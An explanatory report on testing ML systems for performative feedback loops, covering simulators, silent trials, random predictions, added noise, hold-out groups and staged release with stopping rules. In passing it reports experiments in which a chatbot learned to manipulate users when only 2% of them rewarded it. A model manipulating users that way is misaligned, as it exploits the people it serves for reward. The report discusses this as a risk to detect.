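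Changing a simulation's assumptions can change which policy looks best. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* in which people from a group that is often refused loans gradually stop applying. A bank trained to equalise the two groups' average wealth closed the wealth gap and earned about two thirds of the maximum profit. A bank trained for equal opportunity met its target early and then behaved much like a profit-maximising one. It never lent to between 15 and 26% of each group, and women gradually stopped applying.

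In Eutopia, a borrower who repays becomes richer and one who defaults is no worse off than before, which favours generous lending. In FairSense, a borrower who defaults loses between 16 and 40 points, which makes generous lending look riskier. The simulators also measure fairness differently, so their treatment of defaults may not be the only reason their conclusions differ. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) also finds, using mathematical analysis, that the same fairness rule can have opposite long-term effects depending on the conditions in which a bank or school applies it.

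More of the usual data wouldn't settle which assumptions are right. Palit and colleagues explain that standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single approval rule. The datasets don't follow the same people through repeated applications or show what happens when the rule changes, so nobody can use them to estimate how people would respond to a new rule. ML-fairness-gym has a similar limit. According to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*, its makers cautioned that their simulated worlds weren't meant to be highly realistic and that the best policy in them might not be the best in practice.

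### Language models as simulated people

In the simulators described so far, people follow simple rules, such as losing 20 points after a default. Some researchers now use language models to simulate the people instead. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers this way in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* to test whether a recommender system narrows what people see. They gave each simulated shopper a profile based on a real customer's Amazon history. In each cycle, the system showed every shopper a list, the shopper chose one item, and the system retrained on the choices. They ran 15 cycles with 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys.

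In a simulation, recommenders that generate a code for the next item narrowed shoppers' choices less than conventional ones that score each item separately. This would be hard to test with real customers, because each system changes the data it later learns from and the experiment would have to continue through many retrainings. But the simulated shoppers had to choose something from every list. A real customer who disliked the whole list could leave, which would change the audience and the next round of training data.

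The best evidence for simulated users comes from *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026). Its simulator, ContextSim, gives each simulated user a daily schedule, with a mood, a budget and a reason to visit the site. The researchers applied it to 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, using only information from before each experiment. Its predictions of how many pages people would visit matched the real results better than those of rival simulators. They also used it to choose settings for a live recommender. With those settings, the average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.521 for the original system and 0.535 for settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure on old records.

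This is a much stronger test than asking whether simulated users sound human. But the test measured engagement, which can rise while people get less of what they want, as in the Twitter audit. It also compared versions of a system over the length of an ordinary experiment, and didn't check whether simulated users change as real ones do over many rounds of retraining.

Language models are much less accurate at imitating particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as that person in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the model's answers and the real person's averaged 0.20, so the model's answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

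| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the answers were random | 0.629 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |

An accuracy of 1 would mean that every answer matched. Adding hundreds of personal answers to basic demographics barely improved accuracy. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, which is a serious weakness for studying loops. The NarxCare loop begins with patients who metabolise drugs unusually, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate users when only 2% of them rewarded it. A simulation with too few unusual people could miss both problems.

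Small changes in wording can affect a simulation's results more than the policy under study does. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same player in prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's rate by one point. The better models released since could still be sensitive to format, so a team has to test the one it uses.

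A simulation can match the overall result even if its simulated people don't behave realistically. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language models with people in cooperation games and finds that a simulated group can resemble a human one even when its members behave differently from real individuals. This could mislead a team that wants to change the system, because two populations with the same average today may respond differently to a new threshold. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that simulated people may be consistent over a short period but drift over a longer one, or respond unrealistically to incentives. Both are problems for a feedback study, which needs to model long periods and changed incentives accurately.

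For now, simulated people seem most useful for screening versions of a system when someone has compared the simulator with real results, as with ContextSim. A team usually has no such results for a new system or for a feedback loop that takes years. The simple rules in FairSense are less lifelike, but a team can read them and argue about each one.

### Can a simulation rank uncertainties without forecasting?

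She and her colleagues have a good answer to the charge that their environment models are inaccurate. They use the models to find which decisions and uncertainties matter, not to forecast "what exactly will happen in a particular environment". Suppose a team can't agree whether a refusal takes 5 or 15 points off a credit score. The team can move on to another question if the simulated gap hardly changes between those values, but should measure the drop if the gap changes a lot. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, a summary of the project, recommends monitoring the few influential parameters closely and designing interventions around them. Once the system is running, new data can also show whether the environment model was wrong.

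This defence works if the ranking stays the same under other reasonable assumptions. But a parameter's share of the variance depends on how widely the team lets it vary. In the policing case, the regression implies that raising the discovery rate outside hotspots by 10 percentage points lowers the unfairness score by about 3.5 points, while the same increase inside hotspots raises it by about 1.3 points. The table multiplies these effects by the ranges She and colleagues used, and then by another pair of ranges.

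| Ranges | Effect of discovery outside hotspots | Effect of discovery inside hotspots |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 20–50% outside, 80–100% inside | 10.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Alternative: 20–30% outside, 50–100% inside | 3.5 points | 6.4 points |

The ranking reverses even though only the team's uncertainty about the simulated world has changed. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the effects follow a straight line beyond the values tested. But the alternative ranges are plausible, since patrols may well miss more than a fifth of the incidents near them.

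The lending case has a similar problem. The number of points a borrower loses by defaulting explained just 1.4% of the variance, but the simulation varied it only from 16 to 40, while Liu and colleagues had assumed 150. If the two scales are comparable, extending the regression line to 150 points would give this parameter about twice the effect of the lending policy on the equal-opportunity bank's results. Such a long extrapolation isn't reliable, but it is a good reason to run the simulation again with larger losses.

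When the choice is between types, such as two models, the ranking depends on which options the team includes. If She and colleagues had compared two similar neural networks instead of a neural network and boosted trees, the type of model might have explained very little.

A team can test its ranking of parameters by widening the range of each doubtful one and checking whether the order changes. Covering arrays make this practical, because the lending case takes six minutes when every pair of parameter values is covered. If one parameter stays at the top, the team has a good reason to study it first. If the order keeps changing, the team needs better evidence about the ranges before it can use the ranking.

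Testing wider parameter ranges won't show the effect of a response that the simulation leaves out. FairSense's lending case has no parameter for people who stop applying after a refusal, so it can't rank that effect. Suppose 100 people from one group apply and the bank approves 40. If 40 of the people it refused never apply again, the bank can approve the same 40 people next time and its approval rate will rise from 40% to 67%. The measured gap between the groups may shrink even though nobody new has received a loan.

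## What can a trial with real people show before full release?

A trial can show how people respond to predictions only if somebody acts on them. In the cheapest kind, called a *silent trial* or shadow mode, a model scores real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. The hospital from the earlier examples could run its readmission model silently for six months and learn how often patients with a score of 40% were readmitted. But the trial couldn't reveal a performative effect, because the scores wouldn't affect any patient's care.

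Silent trials are still useful for finding other faults. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After corrections, the area under the curve was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

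Baumann reports a silent trial of a model that listed the 100 people most at risk of homelessness. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, and only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance under the existing process. Using the model would therefore have sent help to different people. The silent trial did not show whether the help would have kept them housed, so the team planned a randomised trial to test this.

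*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, most of which reported accuracy measures. The head of a project drafting guidelines wants to make silent trials mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Silent trials would catch failures like the kidney model's, but a hospital that ran only a silent trial would not learn how the model changes care. Few developers go further. Researchers found clinical effectiveness evaluations for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

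### Assigning predictions at random

The most direct test for a performative effect is to give people random predictions and see whether their outcomes differ. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning each person a prediction of 0 or 1 by the equivalent of a coin flip. Staff act on the prediction as they normally would, and the team compares how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. A real model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ anyway, but a coin flip removes that difference. The team can also run the test before it has trained a model.

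Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of people needed in each group as

```
N = 3.841 × [ 2(a + b) − (a + b)² ] / [ 2(a − b)² ]
```

Here a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the results are from what equal outcome rates would produce. A value above 3.841, the critical value, is significant at the 5% level.

If the rates are 20% and 30%, the formula gives 3.841 × 0.75 / 0.02, or about 144 people per group. If they are 20% and 21%, it gives about 12,500, so a difference one-tenth as large requires almost 90 times as many people.

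These numbers are too low for planning a trial. The formula gives the sample size at which the average result would just reach the critical value. Actual results vary around that average, so a trial of this size would miss the effect about half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which takes about 290 people per group in the first case and 25,600 in the second.

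A trial can miss a small effect, as Gower-Winter and Krempl's case study shows. They used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data for men's clothing, position had a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.014). In samples of 100,000, the test detected this effect only 52% of the time.

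They call the effects that a trial is too small to detect reliably its *region of indistinguishability*. With 1,000 people per group and an outcome rate of 20% under one prediction, their formula puts any increase of less than about 3.6 percentage points in this region. They suggest that deployment may be inappropriate if the effects are subtle, testing is costly or unethical, and no other method is available. Applied generally, this rule would exclude many useful systems, because every trial leaves some effects undetectable. A team could instead decide the smallest effect that would matter and plan a trial large enough to detect it. For a system that scores a million people, an increase of one percentage point means 10,000 more outcomes.

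The test can also miss an effect when predictions affect people in different ways. Suppose a high-risk label cuts readmissions from 30% to 20% among patients who live alone, because a nurse arranges help for them. Among the rest, the label raises readmissions from 20% to 30%, because doctors become quicker to readmit them. If the two groups are the same size, the overall readmission rate is 25% with or without the label, and the test detects no difference. A significant difference is still good evidence of an effect, but a null result doesn't rule one out. The hospital could test each group separately, but each test would need as many patients as the original one.

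The ethical problem is more serious. Scores assigned by coin flip would label half of the sickest patients as safe. Doctors who knew the scores were random would ignore them, and the trial would measure nothing, but if the hospital hid this, it would be deceiving doctors about their own patients. Random predictions are easier to defend where a mistake does little harm, as when choosing where a shirt appears on a web page.

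A team can often randomise who gets help while keeping the predictions accurate. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial of a model that predicts who will go to jail. A mental health centre could offer extra outreach to only a limited number of people, so the researchers randomly assigned people either to be eligible for it or to get only the existing service. Within the eligible group, they chose people from every level of predicted risk. The people who benefit most from outreach may not be those at highest risk, and comparing the two groups at each level shows who they are.

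The comparison group in such a trial also allows a fair test of accuracy, because the extra help hasn't changed its outcomes. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) reweights the treated group's records so that the test can include them too. In simulations, this led to better choices between models than using the comparison group alone.

### Adding a little noise

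A team can also make small random changes to real predictions and watch for their effect on later ones. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a random amount to each live prediction and record the amount. In the simplest case, they estimate the strength of the feedback as

```
feedback = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)
```

If adding one point to a patient's score today raises the next score by 0.2 points on average, the feedback is 0.2. Only the system's own influence can connect the noise to the next prediction, so any connection means there is a loop. The team doesn't need to know the loop's path in advance, so the method is useful for finding the hidden loops between systems that worried Sculley and colleagues.

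But estimating feedback with small noise takes a lot of data. Suppose other causes move a patient's next score up or down by about 10 points, and the team adds noise of about 2 points (both standard deviations). With 10,000 patients, the standard error of the estimate is 10 / (2 × 100), or 0.05, so the team could clearly detect feedback of 0.2. With noise of 1 point, the team would need 40,000 patients for the same precision.

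The hospital's nurses phone everyone who scores at least 30%, so a patient with a score of 60% would still get a call if the noise lowered it to 58%. The noise would change care only for patients near the threshold, so the hospital would need more patients or would have to concentrate on those near the threshold. But this is much easier to justify than deciding who gets a call by coin flip.

Wager and colleagues tried the method in what they call a pilot study of a classifier in a search engine. They were concerned that connecting the classifier more closely to other predictive systems could create a feedback loop. They used about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs rather than adding noise to live searches. They fitted the model to half the records and added artificial feedback to the other half. One kind of feedback rule raised a feature's next value when the feature was already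 high and the model's prediction was positive. The method recovered the general shape of this feedback. This tests the statistics fairly, but it doesn't show whether the real search engine had a loop.

The noise method detects only effects that feed back into the model's own predictions. If a low score harmed a patient and the hospital never scored that patient again, the method would miss the harm. The coin-flip test would count that patient's outcome, but it can't show whether the effect feeds back into the model.

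### Learning from past predictions

A team can sometimes estimate a performative effect from records it already has, but only if those records include the old predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, train a second model to predict a person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. The team can then enter a new model's predictions to see what outcomes to expect.

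Past records often can't show whether a model's predictions affect outcomes, because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. Suppose x is an applicant's debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and a lender's old model predicted a default risk of 0.5x. The lender charged more interest when the prediction was higher, which made default more likely, so the true default rate was 0.1 + 0.2x plus 0.3 times the prediction. The default rate in the records is 0.1 + 0.35x, but it would be the same if predictions had no effect and debt alone accounted for the 0.35x. If the lender instead charged everyone the lowest interest rate, applicants with the most debt would default 30% of the time under the first explanation and 45% under the second.

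Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which records can separate the explanations:

- **The predictions contained some randomness.** Applicants with the same debt then received different predictions, and the lender can compare them.
- **The old model was more complicated than the real relationship.** If it predicted 0.5x² and debt itself has a straight-line effect, any curve in the default rate must come from the predictions.
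- **The predictions fell into categories.** A jump in outcomes where the label changes then reveals the label's effect, as in the comparison of Wisconsin students near a cutoff.

Randomness is the safest basis for measuring how predictions change outcomes, because the other two depend on assumptions that the lender can't fully check from its records. If debt has a nonlinear effect on the outcome, the lender would wrongly attribute that effect to its predictions. To apply the result from a cutoff to all applicants, it would have to assume that the label affects everyone equally.

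Mendler-Dünner and colleagues added artificial effects to census data and found that including the old prediction as a feature helped in all three situations. When none of the three applied, including it made forecasts for a new model worse. They recommend using the method only for small changes to a model, because its conclusions depend more on assumptions as the new predictions get further from the old ones.

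### When people affect one another

Randomising individuals works badly if a prediction about one person affects someone else. Nurses who spend more time on flagged patients have less for the others, so the comparison group gets worse care than it would without the model. This makes the model look better than it is. Doctors who see scores for half their patients may also learn which patterns lead to high risk scores and use that knowledge when treating the other half, which hides part of the model's effect.

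One solution is to randomise whole clinics or regions. This takes more people, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a *design effect*:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r
```

Here m is the number of patients per clinic and r is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. If r is 0.02 and each clinic has 50 patients, the design effect is 1.98. The trial that needed 290 people per group would then need about 575, or 12 clinics per group. Even with 500 patients per clinic, it would need seven clinics per group, so comparing two large hospitals can't replace the trial.

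Online platforms face a similar problem when they compare recommendation algorithms. Suppose a new algorithm finds little-known videos that people enjoy, raising the click rate from 10% to 12%. If both algorithms train on everyone's clicks, the old one learns about the videos too, and its rate might rise to 11%. The platform would then measure only half the true improvement. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) calls this *symbiosis bias* and reports evidence of it in a large test on a global platform.

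Training each algorithm only on data from its own users reduced the bias in Brennan and Lin's simulations, but it leaves each algorithm with less data. An algorithm that gets 5% of users in the trial would learn from far fewer clicks than after a full release, so the trial could understate its eventual performance. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes keeping all the data and weighting records differently for each algorithm, which depends on learning the right weights.

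### Hold-out groups

Comparing a hold-out group's outcomes with everyone else's shows the model's effect, and retraining on the group's records avoids the bias that Liley and colleagues found in naive updating. Records of patients who were scored but not treated aren't a good substitute, because their doctors had seen the score and decided against treating them.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study how large the group should be for retraining. They choose the size n that minimises

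```
total cost = n × (cost per person without a score)
           + (N − n) × (cost per person with a score
                        trained on n people)
```

N is the number of people in the hold-out group plus the number who will get the updated score. A larger hold-out group leaves more people without a score but makes the next version more accurate for the rest.

The main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. It assumes 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000. The best size was 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method that makes fewer assumptions gave 13,313. Both methods used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more records, so another hospital system couldn't simply copy these sizes.

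The best group size grows more slowly than the population. If prediction error is inversely proportional to the number of training records, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many pregnancies would need a group only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a size somewhat above the estimate, because a group that is too small makes the next score worse for everybody, while the harm from an oversized group falls only on its extra members.

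A hold-out group large enough for retraining may still be too small to show that the score works. Based on the pre-eclampsia figures, going without a score raises a woman's risk by an estimated 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, or 17 to 32 extra cases in the hold-out group of 10,271 women. With a group that size, the hospital system would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 points or more. A team that wants to use the group for both retraining and testing the score should calculate the size needed for each and choose the larger.

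Those extra cases are the main objection to hold-out groups. Doctors are supposed to do what is best for each patient, but for patients in a hold-out group they don't get information that might help. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing which patients go into the group.

| Who goes without a score | Main advantage | Main problem |
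|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen patients | They represent the whole population | Doctors lack information for some patients, who haven't consented |
| Everyone at randomly chosen clinics | Patients at the same clinic get the same standard of care | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the clinics may be unrepresentative |
| Volunteers | They have agreed to it | They differ from other patients, so the next score may be worse for groups that rarely volunteer |

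Chislett and colleagues point out that hold-out patients can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. They argue that random hold-out groups are better for patients as a whole, because without them the score becomes less accurate for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a version of this. Under their assumptions, the total cost of naive retraining or of never updating grows at least in proportion to the population, while the cost of a well-chosen hold-out strategy grows more slowly.

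This is a good argument for a health service, but a weak one for a woman who develops pre-eclampsia because she had no score. It also assumes that nobody can work out how the score changed each treatment decision, but a hospital with detailed treatment records might be able to do so and not need a hold-out group. Both papers accept that some outcomes are too serious to justify withholding a score, and Chislett and colleagues say that even consent may not justify it in those cases.

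The objection to withholding the score from some people is weakest at launch, when nobody knows whether the score helps. If a trial then shows a large benefit, withholding the score becomes harder to defend, even though scores with large effects also distort their training data most. The hospital could reduce the burden by choosing a new group to go without the score shortly before each update, which also keeps the records recent.

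### Staged release

In a staged release, a team introduces a model at a few sites and adds more if the results are acceptable. If it chooses the order at random, the sites still waiting serve as a comparison group. The Veterans Health Administration did this when it extended its opioid reviews to more patients.

The team has to monitor more than accuracy, which can mislead after release. Feng and colleagues list several ways in which a readmission model's monitoring data could become biased. Staff might run the model only for difficult cases, or too early in a patient's stay. Patients might choose or avoid the hospital because of it. A hospital might also be more likely to readmit someone from the emergency department because the model had rated them as high risk, which would make the prediction look correct. For the hospital in the example, this suggests tracking at least the following:

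| What to track | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who get a call | Nurses have started to ignore the list or can't keep up with it |
| Deaths and readmissions among flagged patients | The calls help, or shorter calls have stopped helping |
| Deaths and readmissions among unflagged patients | Doctors treat a low score as a reason to do less |
| Past admissions, length of stay and other inputs | The model's decisions are returning as features |
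| Which patients staff score, and when | The data no longer represent all patients |

The team can separate performative drift from outside change by comparing each quantity with its value in a hold-out group or at sites still waiting for the model. Suppose the readmission rate was 20% everywhere before release, and a year later it is 18% at sites with the model and 23% at sites without it. An ageing population or a bad flu season would affect both groups, so outside change raised the rate by three percentage points and the model lowered it by five. A team that looked only at sites with the model would have estimated a reduction of two points. The comparison fails if the model also affects the waiting sites, for instance by sending them patients.

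A team without a comparison group can alternate the predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes dividing cases by the value of a feature, imposing one prediction on each group, and swapping the predictions after a fixed period. Suppose a lender approves applicants under 40 and refuses older ones for three months, then does the reverse. If applications from each age group rise whenever the lender approves that group and fall when it doesn't, the decisions are probably the cause, because the effects of something like a recession wouldn't reverse on the lender's schedule.

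The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on real datasets with artificial feedback. Detection was usually reliable when the feedback was strong, but the method failed on credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, although they had set the significance level at 1%. Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish the two kinds of drift. One of the two they tried never detected the feedback, because it detects rising errors and the feedback didn't make the model less accurate.

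It is better to test early in a release, because once a model has settled at a stable point, the data stop changing and there is no performative drift left to detect, even if the model is still shaping outcomes. The alternating method requires deliberately wrong decisions, and few lenders could refuse good applicants because of their age, even for three months.

A staged release needs a stopping rule that the team writes before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who want the model to succeed can explain away each bad sign, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. Feng and colleagues describe how to set an alarm limit in advance so that a working model has only a small chance of triggering it. If a hospital checks its data five times during a trial and stops at any result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Requiring significance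 at the 1% level each time keeps that chance below 5%.

A small trial can miss serious harm, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. The team should therefore also specify in the rule what it must show before adding more sites. For example, the hospital might require the data to rule out a rise in the death rate of more than one percentage point. If 5% of patients normally die and the model doesn't change that, the trial needs about 7,500 patients per group for an 80% chance of meeting this requirement, and more if the hospital randomises clinics instead of individual patients. A hospital that can't enrol that many could accept a larger margin, but it should state that in the rule.

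Each stage also has to last long enough for the slowest feedback loop on the team's map to appear, which may take a year for the readmission model. Some effects depend on scale, so nurses may have enough time for the calls when 10% of clinics use the score but too little when all of them do. The stopping rule should therefore stay in force after the last clinic joins, with a hold-out group for comparison and a named person who can switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals manage AI after release, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.
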